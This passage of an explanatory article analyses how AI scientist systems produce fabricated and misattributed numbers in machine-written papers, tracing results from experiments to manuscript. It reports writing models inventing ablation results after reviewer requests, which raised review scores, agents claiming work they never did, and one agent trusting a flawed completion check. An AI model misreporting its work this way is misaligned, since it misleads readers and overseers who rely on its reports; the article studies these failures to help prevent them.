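# How the writing stage of AI scientist systems produces fabricated numbers, and how to design it so that it does not

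## From experiment to manuscript in an AI scientist system

An AI scientist system is software in which language models plan a study, run its experiments and write the paper, with little or no human work. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes the goal as the complete scientific workflow, from hypothesis through experiments to manuscript, and *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) uses almost the same definition. Some systems work in chemistry or biology, a few with laboratory robots, but *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that most are in computer science, machine learning and language processing. Machine learning suits them because its experiments are programs that train a model, test it and save a score.

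In many AI scientist systems, the language model that drafts the paper also writes the numbers in its results table, generating "0.820" the same way it generates the surrounding words. Whether those numbers match the experiments depends on what information the model received and what the system checks afterwards. The finished paper looks like any other conference paper, and readers assume that every number in the table came from a computation.

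### What each stage hands on

Surveys divide the workflow into different numbers of stages (six for Tie and colleagues, eight for Kong and colleagues, who include rebuttals and posters), but the order is nearly always the same: an idea, code to test it, runs of that code, analysis, writing, and automated review. One example is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with researchers at several universities. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a paper the system wrote scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. They then withdrew the paper, as planned.

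The AI Scientist begins with a research area that its user chooses. A language model proposes ideas within it, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan, and the system discards ideas that are too similar to published work. The plan that passes to the next stage describes only intended work, such as which methods to compare, how often to repeat a run and which extra tests to make. The plan also tends to remain available in later stages. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) presents a pipeline of six language-model agents that keeps the idea, hypotheses, code and outputs in one shared folder, so the description of a planned experiment can sit next to the output of one that ran.

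A model then turns the plan into a Python script, and the system runs it. If the script stops with an error, the system stores the error message, marks the attempt as "buggy" and may try to repair it later. If the script finishes, it saves metrics such as training and validation losses to files. The system repeats some experiments to see how much the scores vary. It also runs ablations, which remove one component to show how much it contributes. By the end, the working folder holds the output of many attempts, only some of which belong in the paper.

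Analysis starts from these files. One script gathers the repeated runs and computes means and standard deviations, and others draw plots. After each experiment, a language model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. The analysis therefore produces two kinds of record, computed values and written notes, and a system can pass on either or both.

The writing stage covers every step from finished experiments to manuscript, including revisions, and the language model that does this work is called the writing model. In The AI Scientist, the writing model fills in a blank conference template and then goes over the draft several times, and the result is a PDF. The template is in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which tables are written as ordinary text.

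That PDF goes to an automated reviewer. A language model writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of a large conference, and another call to the model, acting as area chair, merges them into one verdict. The reviewer reads only the manuscript. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, a study of a system that extends an existing paper, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) point out that current AI reviewers have no way to compare the text with the actual results.

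Work can return from a later stage to an earlier one. Kong and colleagues note that criticism of a manuscript may require new experiments, and that errors can spread from stage to stage where nothing checks for them. Jr. AI Scientist also has a shorter loop, in which the writing model receives review comments and revises the text in response. A comment may ask for an experiment, which the writing model cannot run at that point.

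### An invented study

The following study and all its numbers are invented. An AI scientist system sets out to improve an image classifier, whose score is the share of test images it labels correctly. The system plans to compare a new method with an existing one, the baseline, running each three times. It also plans an ablation, which tests the new method with one component removed.

A *condition* is one experimental setting, such as a method on a dataset. Testing the baseline and the new method on this set of images gives two conditions. A condition usually gets several runs because training involves chance, for example in the model's starting values and the order of the training images. A *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, which fixes these chance elements for one run. In the invented study, the baseline scores 0.812 with seed 1 and 0.806 with seed 2, although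 the method and the data are the same.

| Condition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.006 |
| New method | 0.826 | 0.814 | crashed | 0.820 | 0.008 (two seeds) |
| Ablation | never ran | never ran | never ran | none | none |

The standard deviation measures how widely the runs scatter around their mean. For n runs with scores xᵢ and mean x̄, the sample standard deviation is

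s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

The squared distances happen to add up to 0.000072 for both methods. The baseline has three runs, so the formula divides this sum by 2 and takes the square root, which gives 0.006. The new method has only two runs, so the divisor is 1 and the result is 0.00849, which rounds to 0.008.

A *raw result file* is a file that the experiment code itself writes, such as a JSON, CSV or log file of metrics. In the invented study, one such file contains the line `{"condition": "baseline", "seed": 1, "accuracy": 0.812}`. Five such files hold a score, the crashed run left an error log, and the ablation left nothing. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which traces the numbers in agent-written papers to the agents' own files, draws a similar boundary. It accepts machine-written result files and logs as evidence but excludes the paper's source, the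 code and any notes, because a number in an agent's prose or code does not show that an experiment produced it.

A *result summary* is a shortened account of the results, often written by a language model, which the system passes on in place of the raw files. In the invented study, it reads "about 0.82 across seeds". A file of any format is a summary if something condensed the values after the experiment code wrote them. In Jr. AI Scientist, for example, the summary is a JSON file. A system can also keep both raw files and a summary and use them for different purposes. In the pipeline of *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), quantitative claims must be traceable to merged outputs and raw files, while a memory summary only guides interpretation.

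The phrase "about 0.82 across seeds" is true, since the new method's mean is 0.820 and its two completed runs used different seeds. But it leaves out the third decimal, the standard deviation, the number of runs, the crash, and the fact that the ablation was never run. A results table has a cell or a caption for nearly all of these.

### The same study in the manuscript

The writing model receives the summary and produces a results table. The table lists "0.820 ± 0.006 over three seeds" for the new method and, in a row below, 0.811 for the ablation.

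The 0.820 in the table is correct, but partly by luck. "About 0.82" fits any mean from 0.815 up to 0.825, so nothing in the summary supported the final zero. If the true mean had been 0.823, the writing model could have produced 0.820 from the same summary.

"Over three seeds" is false because the plan called for three runs and only two finished. The phrase is a wrong statement about how the experiment was run. It is neither a fabricated result nor a result in the wrong place, since the seed count is not a measurement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues list similar errors in real papers by AI agents, taken from the written verdicts of an AI judge. One paper claims ten seeds when nine ran, and another claims 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320.

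The "± 0.006" is a *misattributed number*, a value that a run produced, or that a script computed from runs, but that the paper reports for another experiment, metric, condition or statistic. The paper reports 0.006 for the new method, but it is the sample standard deviation of the baseline. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a real case in which a paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value belonged to the baseline run in the agent's files.

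The 0.006 could also have come from a script that divides the new method's sum of squares by n instead of n − 1, as some common software does by default. That gives √(0.000072 / 2) = 0.006. The value would then come from the right runs, but it would be a different statistic from the one in the baseline's row, which uses n − 1. Either way the printed value is the same, so nobody can tell from the paper which one happened. Alfaqeeh and colleagues list both patterns, a value from the wrong model and a value of the wrong statistic.

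The error also makes the result look more certain than it is. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, is a common measure of how precisely the runs estimate the mean. For the new method, the printed values give a standard error of 0.006 / √3, or about 0.0035, while the real values give 0.00849 / √2, or about 0.0060. The method beats the baseline by 0.008, which is 2.3 times the standard error from the printed values but only 1.3 times the real one. Even the real standard error is a rough estimate because it comes from two runs.

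The 0.811 in the ablation row is a *fabricated number*, a value that the paper reports as a result but that no computation produced. It is very believable because it lies just under the baseline's 0.812, about where a reader would expect the new method to score without the component that is supposed to help. Miyai and colleagues saw real cases of fabricated ablations during development. When an AI reviewer criticized a paper for insufficient ablation studies, the writing model often added ones that had never been run, and the review score went up.

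Calling the 0.811 fabricated is safe here because the example stipulates that the ablation never ran. An auditor who finds no trace of a value from a real paper has weaker grounds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and marked such cases "not found" rather than fabricated, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it. Some of these claims seemed to be figures that the agent had derived while writing, and others quoted earlier literature. An auditor therefore needs evidence about what ran, as well as a failed search for the value, before calling it fabricated.

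The three faults in the invented paper also need different checks. A search of the raw files for 0.811 finds nothing, which at least shows that the number's source needs explaining. A search for 0.006 may well find a match, because a file of computed statistics would contain the baseline's deviation. To catch this error, the check must also establish which condition and which statistic the value belongs to. The claimed seed count must be compared with the list of runs that finished.

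An automated reviewer that has only the PDF cannot make any of these checks. The invented table is internally consistent, with three conditions, plausible scores and an ablation that supports the argument. Luo and colleagues studied other faults, such as data leakage and the misuse of metrics, and found that detection was far more effective with logs and code than with the finished paper alone. In the invented study, the third run's crash is recorded in an error log but not in the summary or the manuscript.

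## What the writing model is given in existing systems

In the invented study, the summary left out the crashed run and the third decimal of a mean. An auditor can find such omissions in a real system by tracing one number in a finished paper back until they reach a raw result file or can trace it no further.

### Following a number backwards

The audit needs the saved drafts and prompts. If a system overwrites the same LaTeX file at every revision, nobody can tell which revision introduced a number.

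1. Find the number in the final LaTeX source and then in each earlier draft, back to the draft where it first appears.
2. Open the full prompt that produced that draft, with any files the model could read, and search for the number with all its digits.
3. If the number is there, note which text contains it. It may be a summary, but it may also be the research plan, a description of a figure, or another paper.
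4. Find out what produced that text, and repeat the search in its inputs until you reach a file that the experiment code wrote.
5. At every step, note whether a program copied the value or a language model generated the text around it.

A model that returns a whole file generates every number in it again, including those it wasn't asked to change, while a model that replaces one marked passage leaves the rest of the file alone. The auditor should therefore count every full regeneration as a point where any number in the paper could have changed, even if none did.

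In the invented study, 0.820 appears in the LaTeX and in the output of the analysis script, but not in the summary between them. This shows that the writing model generated the last digit itself. The number 0.811 is also missing from the summary, and the only earlier trace of an ablation is in the plan.

Tracing one number shows only one path through the system. To judge the whole handover, an auditor should also check who or what wrote the summary, which fields it has, and whether it retains seeds, failed runs and units. The auditor should also check whether the writing model can open the raw files and which slots must contain a number. A *slot* is any place that a template, an instruction or a review comment requires the writing model to fill.

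### The AI Scientist v1: notes and a blank template

The first version of The AI Scientist (2024) is now mostly of historical interest, but what it gives the writing model is the simplest to follow. A person supplies a working experiment as a code template, and the system modifies that code for up to five experiments. Yamada and colleagues print one such template, which uses four toy datasets of points in a plane to train small models of the kind that generate images. At the end of a run, the script writes `final_info.json`, which lists for each dataset the training time, the evaluation loss, the inference time and an estimate of how much the generated points differ from the real ones.

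This raw result file is exact but incomplete. The four values are labeled "means", although the script trains only one model per dataset and has no seed option. Someone who saw only the file could take them for averages over several seeds. The times are in seconds, because the code subtracts two clock readings, but the file has no field for the unit.

In v1, the writing model starts from plain-text, journal-style notes on each experiment. Once the plots exist, the model that takes the notes adds a detailed description of each plot to `notes.txt`. Its prompt includes a reminder that someone else will later write a report from these notes. Aider, a coding assistant that passes requests to a language model and applies its edits, then fills in the LaTeX template section by section. According to Yamada and colleagues, Aider writes the results section by analysing the journal.

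A number in v1's results section can therefore pass through a language model twice, first into the notes and then into the LaTeX. The notes are free text with no fixed fields, so a seed, a unit or a crashed run reaches the writing stage only if the model that took the notes included it. The printed writing prompt names the template file but no result file.

Each slot in v1 is a whole section, and Aider must fill in the results section when its turn comes, even if the notes contain little to report. Aider changes the paper through search-and-replace edits, which limits the damage because a later edit to the introduction leaves the numbers in the results section unchanged.

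### The AI Scientist v2: summaries of a much larger record

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and Lu, 2025) drops the human-written code templates and adds a tree search that tries many versions of an experiment and continues from the most promising ones. The search produces far more output than v1's handful of runs, so a person or a program has to select from it before the writing starts.

The raw data are well organized at first. The prompts for experiment code require each script to save its data in a file called `experiment_data.npy`. Values are grouped by dataset name and, for tuning and ablation runs, also by setting name. The layout has lists of metrics and losses for training and validation data, with one value per epoch (one pass through the training data). It has no entry for the seed, the unit, or which epoch counts as the result, so "the accuracy" of a run could be the last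 value in a list or the highest. Since every script uses the same file name, only the folder shows which attempt a file belongs to.

The system then records each attempt in a structured journal. An entry contains the plan, the code, the metrics, any error message, and comments on the plots from a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images). Failed attempts stay in the journal. Yamada and colleagues present the journal as a machine-readable record for audits, and it would serve well as one. However, the writing model gets a version condensed by a language model, presumably because the full journal is large, with the code and output of dozens of attempts.

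In the plotting and writing prompts, this condensed version consists of JSON summaries. The plotting prompt lists one each for the baseline, the main research experiments and the ablations. The summaries can contain descriptions of figures, the code that drew them, paths to the `.npy` files and key numbers. An error in one of these numbers would carry over into the paper even if the writing model copied it perfectly.

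The writing prompt combines the summaries with five other inputs: the original research idea, the script that drew the final plots, a list of figure files, a vision-language model's descriptions of the figures, and the current LaTeX. Several of these can also supply numbers. The idea predates the first run and includes a draft abstract, a list of planned experiments and a hypothesis about the outcome, so the prompt can contain a planned seed count or an expected gain alongside measured values. In describing a figure, the vision-language model can only estimate the height of a bar unless the chart prints its values. The plotting script may contain numbers as well, because the model that wrote it was allowed to copy single values from the summaries.

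The writing model outputs a complete LaTeX file. Its prompt gives the model no way to open the `.npy` files or the journal. The prompt forbids "any results not in the logs", but it includes only a summary of the logs, so the model can check a value only against that summary.

After writing the first draft, the model revises it over several rounds, in which it receives messages from a LaTeX checker and comments on the figures. The main revision prompt requires the model to return the entire file, even when nothing needs changing. Unlike in v1, the model therefore regenerates every number in the paper in each round that uses this prompt.

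By default, v2 reruns the best implementation of each main stage with three seeds, according to codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a walk-through of the system's code. The means and standard deviations of these reruns go into figures. The writing model receives a figure only as a file name and a description, which is enough to include a plot with error bars but may not give the exact values needed for a table. Unless the summaries also contain the standard deviation, a value like the "± 0.006" in the invented study has no exact source in the prompt.

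The number of seeds has a similar problem, because the configuration sets it to three and it stays at three even if a rerun crashes. The model that checks each attempt for problems may not flag the missing rerun either, since its prompt has an instruction not to criticize weak statistics, on the grounds that the system deals with them later.

Both the writing prompt and the main revision prompt require a file "with no unfilled placeholders". This instruction is probably aimed at leftover template text, but it also covers empty table cells, and the prompt offers no approved wording, such as "not run", for a missing value. Other instructions encourage the model to use the available space and to add hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and further tables to the appendix. But the prompt also requires accurate results and describes negative or inconclusive findings as valid contributions.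 A writing model can meet all of these requirements by deleting the row of an ablation that never ran, though the prompt doesn't mention that option.

The 2026 publication of The AI Scientist seems to have changed little of this. Sakana AI presents it as a consolidation of the earlier work, with a closer look at how better underlying models improve the generated papers. It treats v1 and v2 as two modes of one system, "template-based" and "template-free". It also lists newer models for some tasks. Yamada and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the experiment code, while codepointer gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the repository's default for experiments. The plotting prompt in the supplement matches the passages codepointer quotes from the repository. In the 2026 account of manuscript writing, feedback still comes from LaTeX checks and reviews of figures, neither of which compares a table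 cell with a result file. Yamada and colleagues list "many types of hallucinations" among the system's common failures.

### Does v2's structure prevent invented numbers?

codepointer draws a more favourable conclusion from the same code. According to the walk-through, v2 prevents hallucinated citations, numbers, captions and claims of novelty through four design choices. These are a literature search before an idea becomes final, a plotting model that cannot see the numbers, reruns with different seeds, and a check of the figures in the finished PDF.

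The design of the plotting step best supports this view. The plotting model writes a Python script that loads the `.npy` files when it runs. A filter also removes the metric field from the summaries in the plotting prompt, so the model sees neither the raw arrays nor the headline results. As codepointer argues, a model cannot rewrite what it cannot read. This is true of a curve drawn this way, because the values go from the file to the figure without passing through a language model.

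Even the plotting script is allowed to use numbers that it does not load directly from the result files. The prompt that codepointer quotes lets the script use data "copied from the JSON summaries", and the fuller version in the 2026 supplement directs the model to take key numbers from there. With the metric field gone, such numbers could only come from the remaining text, such as the figure descriptions. The values in a bar chart built this way pass through a language model before they reach the figure, just as they do in a table.

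The argument does not hold for tables and sentences, because a different model writes them. That model has the summaries in its prompt and types the values into the LaTeX itself. Hiding the values would keep it from altering them, but it could still make up others, as the 0.811 in the invented study illustrates. The plotting model can work without the numbers only because a program supplies them later, and the writing prompt includes no such step for table cells.

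codepointer's other three choices protect against different errors. The reruns show whether a good score depended on a lucky seed, but they take place before the writing, so they cannot catch a number that changes in the draft. The PDF check takes a screenshot of each figure and has a vision-language model compare it with the caption and the sentences that mention it. This could expose a sentence that gives a different value from the plot. But the quoted code extracts only figures, and the comparison stays within the paper, so a caption and a plot that repeat the same wrong value would pass. The literature search concerns the novelty of ideas. It is also less strict than codepointer suggests, since the quoted line is an instruction to search before finalizing, which a model could ignore.

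codepointer ends with the advice to stop asking models not to hallucinate and to build structural constraints instead. At the point where v2's results tables come into being, the protection consists largely of such requests. The writing prompt forbids invented results, the main revision prompt forbids invented details, and neither the printed prompts nor the code in the walk-through enforces these rules for numbers in tables.

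### Jr. AI Scientist: four summaries and a folder of other sources

Jr. AI Scientist, which Miyai and colleagues built on v2, uses a coding agent, Claude Code, as its writing model. The agent works in a folder and reads files itself, whereas v2's writing model receives everything in one prompt. The folder contains the conference template. The agent also receives a file of instructions for each section, the code of the proposed method, and the LaTeX source and code of the baseline paper that the system is trying to improve on.

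The results come in four JSON files, one each for the baseline, the improved method, the component ablations and the hyperparameter ablations. Miyai and colleagues say they follow v2's protocol, which suggests that a language model writes these summaries too. They say the files contain experiment descriptions, results and plot paths. They mention no field for seeds, failed runs or units, though any of these could appear in the descriptive text. For the ablations, the agent also receives LaTeX tables that a program generated from the JSON files.

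Many failed attempts never get their own summary. In the second stage of its experiments, the system tries up to 50 changes to the method and stops when one runs without errors and beats the baseline. The writing model receives the code for that successful version. The list of supplied materials does not include a record of the other attempts, which the model would need to report how many changes the system tried.

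The agent can open files, which makes this handover more flexible than v2's, but this helps little with checking numbers if the agent cannot access the raw result files, which Miyai and colleagues do not list among the materials. An auditor should look at the actual folder, since a coding agent can read anything in it, including old drafts and leftover output.

The baseline paper's LaTeX source creates a risk that neither version of The AI Scientist has in this form. A published machine learning paper contains results tables, often for the same method and datasets as the new study, so the writing model has access to baseline values from both the system's own runs and the original paper. Miyai and colleagues provide the LaTeX source mainly to help the agent explain the baseline method, but the agent also uses it to rewrite the related work section and check citations. If the agent copied a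 score from the source into the new results table, the score would be a misattributed number. An audit of this system should therefore search the baseline paper as well as the summaries.

The method's code can also mislead, because it shows what the program can do but not which parts of it a given run used. One of the generated papers extends a technique for detecting which texts a language model was trained on. Miyai and colleagues found that it describes a processing step that is only an option in the code and that the experiments never used. A paper could similarly report a default setting from the code, such as a learning rate, that the actual run had overridden.

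After the first draft, the agent revises the paper in separate passes for logic, formatting, figures and the comments of AI reviewers. It goes through this cycle three times, making twelve passes, and then shortens the paper step by step towards eight pages. Any of these passes could change a number, although an agent that edits files need not regenerate every number.

These revisions also require details that no template requires. One example review comment that Miyai and colleagues give is "important parameter details are missing", a direct request for values. The logic revision checks, among other things, whether each section has enough content. The agent can take the missing details from the four summaries if they are there, but it is still expected to add them if they are not. Miyai and colleagues found descriptions of experiments that had never taken place, despite an explicit instruction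 against them.

Jr. AI Scientist borrows one further step from AI-Researcher, a system that starts from 15 to 20 existing papers. The writing model drafts a short outline of every section before writing the full text. Miyai and colleagues report that this made the generated papers more consistent. It also gives an auditor another model-written text to check between the results and the paper. If the outline includes an ablation that was never run, the full draft will have a place for its result but no value to put there.

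### The handovers compared

The table covers the three systems whose route from results to manuscript is documented above in enough detail to compare.

| | The AI Scientist v1 | The AI Scientist v2 | Jr. AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summary | A language model, as free-text notes | A language model, which condenses the journal | Probably a language model, as in v2; a program makes the ablation tables |
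| Contents | Notes on the runs and descriptions of the plots | Figure descriptions, plotting code, file paths, key numbers | Experiment descriptions, results, paths to plots |
| Seeds | Only if the notes mention them | Reruns feed figures with means and standard deviations; no seed entry in the required data layout | No field named |
| Failed runs | Only if the notes mention them | In the journal; in the summaries only if the condensing model keeps them | No summary file of their own |
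| Units | No field in the example result file | No entry in the required data layout | No field named |
| Raw files open to the writing model | None named in the writing prompt | No | Not among the listed materials, though the agent can read files |
| Slots that demand a number | The results section | "No unfilled placeholders"; extra details and tables for the appendix | Section instructions, review comments, checks for enough content |
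| How revisions treat existing numbers | Search-and-replace edits leave other passages alone | The model regenerates the whole file | Twelve passes by a file-editing agent, then shortening |

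## How missing results become invented or misplaced numbers

In all three systems, the writing model has to fill slots for which its input may contain no value or several values. The way the model generates text helps explain why it then writes a wrong number instead of leaving the slot empty.

### A slot with no value, or with several

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, such as a few digits. For each position the model computes a probability for every possible token, given the context, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far:

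P(next token | context).

The model predicts a digit in a table the same way it predicts a word in a sentence. If the context contains the ablation's accuracy, 0.803, those digits become far more probable than any others, and the model in effect copies them. If the result is missing, the probabilities still have to add up to one, so they spread over values that would look right in that cell, such as the 0.811 in the invented study. The model could also write "Not run", but published tables rarely contain that phrase, and a prompt that forbids placeholders makes it even less likely.

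A different error arises when the context contains several values that could fill the same table cell. If 0.006 and 0.008 are both labelled only "standard deviation", the writing model has to choose between them based on weak cues, such as which appeared last, and may print the baseline's value in the new method's row.

If this account is right, invented numbers should cluster where the experiments produced no result to report. Telling the model not to invent results should help only partly, because it makes invented values less likely but doesn't supply the missing ones. More complete and better labelled results should help more. A writing model given many similar results should misplace values more often than it invents them.

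### Jr. AI Scientist and the limits of a written ban

The invented ablations in Jr. AI Scientist fit this account well. An AI reviewer's comment created a place for new results after the experiments had ended, and the writing model filled it with invented ones. Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They added an instruction that included "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" for cases where feedback requests a new experiment or data the model doesn't have. They also gave the writing model a structured, easy-to-parse summary that described each setting and its result in detail.

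They consider the structured summary particularly important. Even under the ban, the writing model tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments. A model can probably follow such a ban only if its input shows which results are missing. When free-text notes don't mention an ablation, it may never have run, or the note-taker may have left it out. A complete list of settings and outcomes shows which is the case.

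The two remedies together did not stop the problem. Miyai and colleagues found descriptions of auxiliary experiments that never took place in at least two of the three papers they released, in ablations and analyses rather than in the main results, where an error is easier to notice. The system had written 18 papers, six for each baseline paper, and an author who knew the baseline well chose the best of each six for release after examining the text, results and code.

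The review scores were a poor guide to which papers contained fabricated results. In one set of six papers, an automated reviewer gave the chosen paper a 6 and others 6.25 and 6.50. When Miyai and colleagues read the higher-scoring papers, they found more hallucinated values and claims. A developer who selected papers or tuned prompts by review score alone could therefore end up with more invented results.

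All of this comes from the system's developers, who don't report how many drafts contained an invented ablation before or after each change. They also changed other parts of the writing stage. For example, they say that using a program to convert the ablation summaries to LaTeX tables significantly reduced transcription errors, but they give no figures for this either. The observations support the mechanism, but we can't tell from them how much each remedy contributed.

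### Agents with access to their own files

In Jr. AI Scientist, the writing model got its results mainly from a summary. If summaries were the only cause of invented or misplaced numbers, an agent that runs the experiments, keeps the files and writes the paper in one workspace should make few such errors.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions. Its benchmark has 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, an agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work proposed by a scientist who worked on the paper. The agent then runs experiments and submits a new paper with its code and logs. There is no time limit, and the software restarts the agent up to five times to let it check and improve its work. The task description also requires numbers in the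 paper to trace to a log entry.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and 114 failed the integrity check by an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. The agents had access to the files and a written rule, but these did not prevent either fault.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed these verdicts. The judge had graded every paper four times, producing 540 judgments. Combining the four grades left 2,376 yes-or-no integrity checks, of which 469 failed.

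| What the check concerns | Share of checks that failed |
|---|---|
| Match between code and paper | 52% |
| Traceability of reported numbers | 38% |
| Disclosure of what was held fixed | 32% |
| Adherence to the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what was executed | 26% |
| Honesty about baselines | 8% |
| Selective reporting | 5% |
| Hard-coded values | 1% |
| Use of external code | 1% |

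The failures were mostly mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. Hard-coded values, the judge's term for values typed into the code in place of a measurement, were very rare. Most of these agents seem to have run real experiments and then described them wrongly.

The exact percentages depend on the judge. All four of GPT-6 Astra's grades agreed on 90% of the benchmark's checks. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with different software, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6.

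### Misplaced values and chance matches

A failed traceability check doesn't show whether a number is invented or misplaced. To tell the two apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They judged 158 traceable and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 53 unsupported. For 47 of these, the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different result. They found no source for the other 6.

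Their sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already tied to a source. To correct for this, they weighted each number by the inverse of its chance of selection, which lowered the share of unsupported numbers with a value elsewhere in the files from 89% to 81%. They give one example of each recurring pattern:

| Pattern | What the paper reports | Where the value occurs in the files |
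|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The final fidelity of the baseline run |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that uses raw input | A mean error of 0.1437 for a model with a learned encoder |
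| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum gates | A log line that records a time of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting instead of result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a training configuration |

The labels look reasonably reliable. Two annotators agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although both were on the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, 15 stayed the same and the other five all changed towards "wrong source". The annotators may therefore have accepted some misplaced values as traceable.

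Finding a value elsewhere in an agent's files doesn't prove that the agent took it from there. The files can contain thousands of numbers, and a short decimal may match one of them by chance. While testing their checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed 1,351 reported numbers so that each was certainly wrong. About 88% of the altered values still matched some entry in the files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers and these matched at the same rate, about 47 would have had a match and 6 would not. The labelled sample has the same counts, so the split alone can't show that misplacement is more common than invention.

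The examples are better evidence. The fidelity of 0.9992 is very likely a misplaced value, since the quantity is the same and the digits match to four places. The gate multiplier of 1.57 is less likely to be misplaced, because an agent would have little reason to take it from a timer. The agent may have calculated it while writing, or invented it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that matches with unrelated lines occurred in only a few cases, but they don't count the other patterns. Misattribution clearly happens in these papers and may well be the main fault, but its share is probably lower than 81%.

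As noted earlier, a number without a match doesn't prove invention either, though some of the six had no candidate source at all.

### What file access changes

These findings show that a system can produce wrong numbers even when no separate model condenses the results and the writing model can open every file, so summaries can't be the only cause.

However, the mechanism depends on what is in the context when the model writes the number, and a file on disk isn't automatically in the context. The agents' median running times ranged from 1.3 to 19.5 hours. After a long session, an agent might write its results section from its own notes or from output it saw hours earlier, and would then be relying on a summary it had made itself. Neither study reports which text was in the context when each wrong number appeared, so this remains a possibility.

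An agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In one session that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. It then built a completion check from the script's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. The agent could read the files, but none of them recorded the gap, and it continued to trust the check in later reviews.

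The amount of material in the files may also affect which error occurs. The errors reported in Jr. AI Scientist were mostly numbers invented for experiments that had never run. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had large folders of similar results, and many of their errors look like misplaced values. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but the two studies used different models, tasks and ways of finding errors, so the comparison is weak.

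Running time offers another rough test, because a longer session should leave more similar values to confuse. Across all 135 papers, longer runs tended to have lower integrity scores. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the task, the effect shrank from −5.21 to −0.61 points per unit of log hours and was no longer statistically significant, because the slower agents were also the less reliable ones. This result doesn't support the mechanism, but it doesn't refute it either, because hours are a crude measure of how many candidate values an agent had in front of it.

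### Which stage introduces the error

A wrong number may also predate the writing stage. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation method that helps to distinguish errors introduced in writing from earlier ones. A coding agent extracts the numbers from a paper's tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a claim. It compares each claim with the code and stored logs, and runs the code if those are inconclusive.

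The method uses "fabrication" for any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, so the word covers much more than the fabricated numbers defined earlier. It has three classes:

- **Data fabrication:** the input data in the paper is not the data that the code uses.
- **Experiment fabrication:** the code doesn't carry out the procedure that the paper describes.
- **Result fabrication:** the reported value differs from the one that the code produced.

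Chen and colleagues applied the method to 6,978 claims from 144 papers, some written by fully automated systems and some by AI authors with human help. The agent confirmed 50.0% of the claims and could not verify 28.8%. It classed 16.8% as experiment fabrication, 3.0% as result fabrication and 1.4% as data fabrication.

Only the result class points clearly to the writing stage. It contains 206 claims, or 14% of all the mismatches. In 85.9% of these, the paper contradicts a stored log or results file, so the experiment had produced a value and the paper gave a different one. For example, a paper by an automated system called FARS reports a change of about 10 percentage points, but its results file records 2.2, and no results file in the repository supports the larger figure. Gap-filling explains such a case only if the correct value was missing from the writing model's context.

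Most of the 1,174 claims in the experiment class have a different origin. 44.6% involve code that simulates or hard-codes part of the experiment, and 24.0% involve a wrong formula or metric. Even if the writing model copied these values perfectly, the paper would still be misleading. The failure rate for hard-coded values was only 1% in *Into the Unknown*, where the agents were mostly newer and had a working codebase to build on.

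However, another 18.8% of the experiment class, about 220 claims, could have come from either stage. In these cases the code runs in a different way or order from the paper's description, and the error may be in the code or in the writing model's description of it. If all of these were writing errors, the writing stage's share of the mismatches would rise from 14% to about 29%.

Even 29% might be too low because of how the method labels claims. A claim with several faults gets the label of the earliest one, so a misreported value from a faulty experiment counts only as experiment fabrication. An ablation that the writing model invented may have no code, and the method labels claims without relevant code as unverifiable rather than fabricated. The 0.811 in the invented study could therefore be among the roughly 2,000 unverifiable claims.

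Human experts checked the 144 mismatches that the method found in 30 papers and confirmed 142. They agreed with the assigned class for 119 of the 142, so the split between stages is less certain than the mismatches themselves. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many mismatches the method misses.

Their sample also includes 30 papers by The AI Scientist, 43% of which contained at least one mismatch. In an older evaluation of the same system, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran v1 with GPT-4o on small film-recommendation experiments. Four of the seven resulting papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. This result is now mainly of historical interest, and Beel and colleagues don't separate invented values from misplaced ones. They also found the placeholder "Conclusions Here" in the output, so a writing model of that generation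 sometimes left a slot unfilled.

### Is the model more important than the design?

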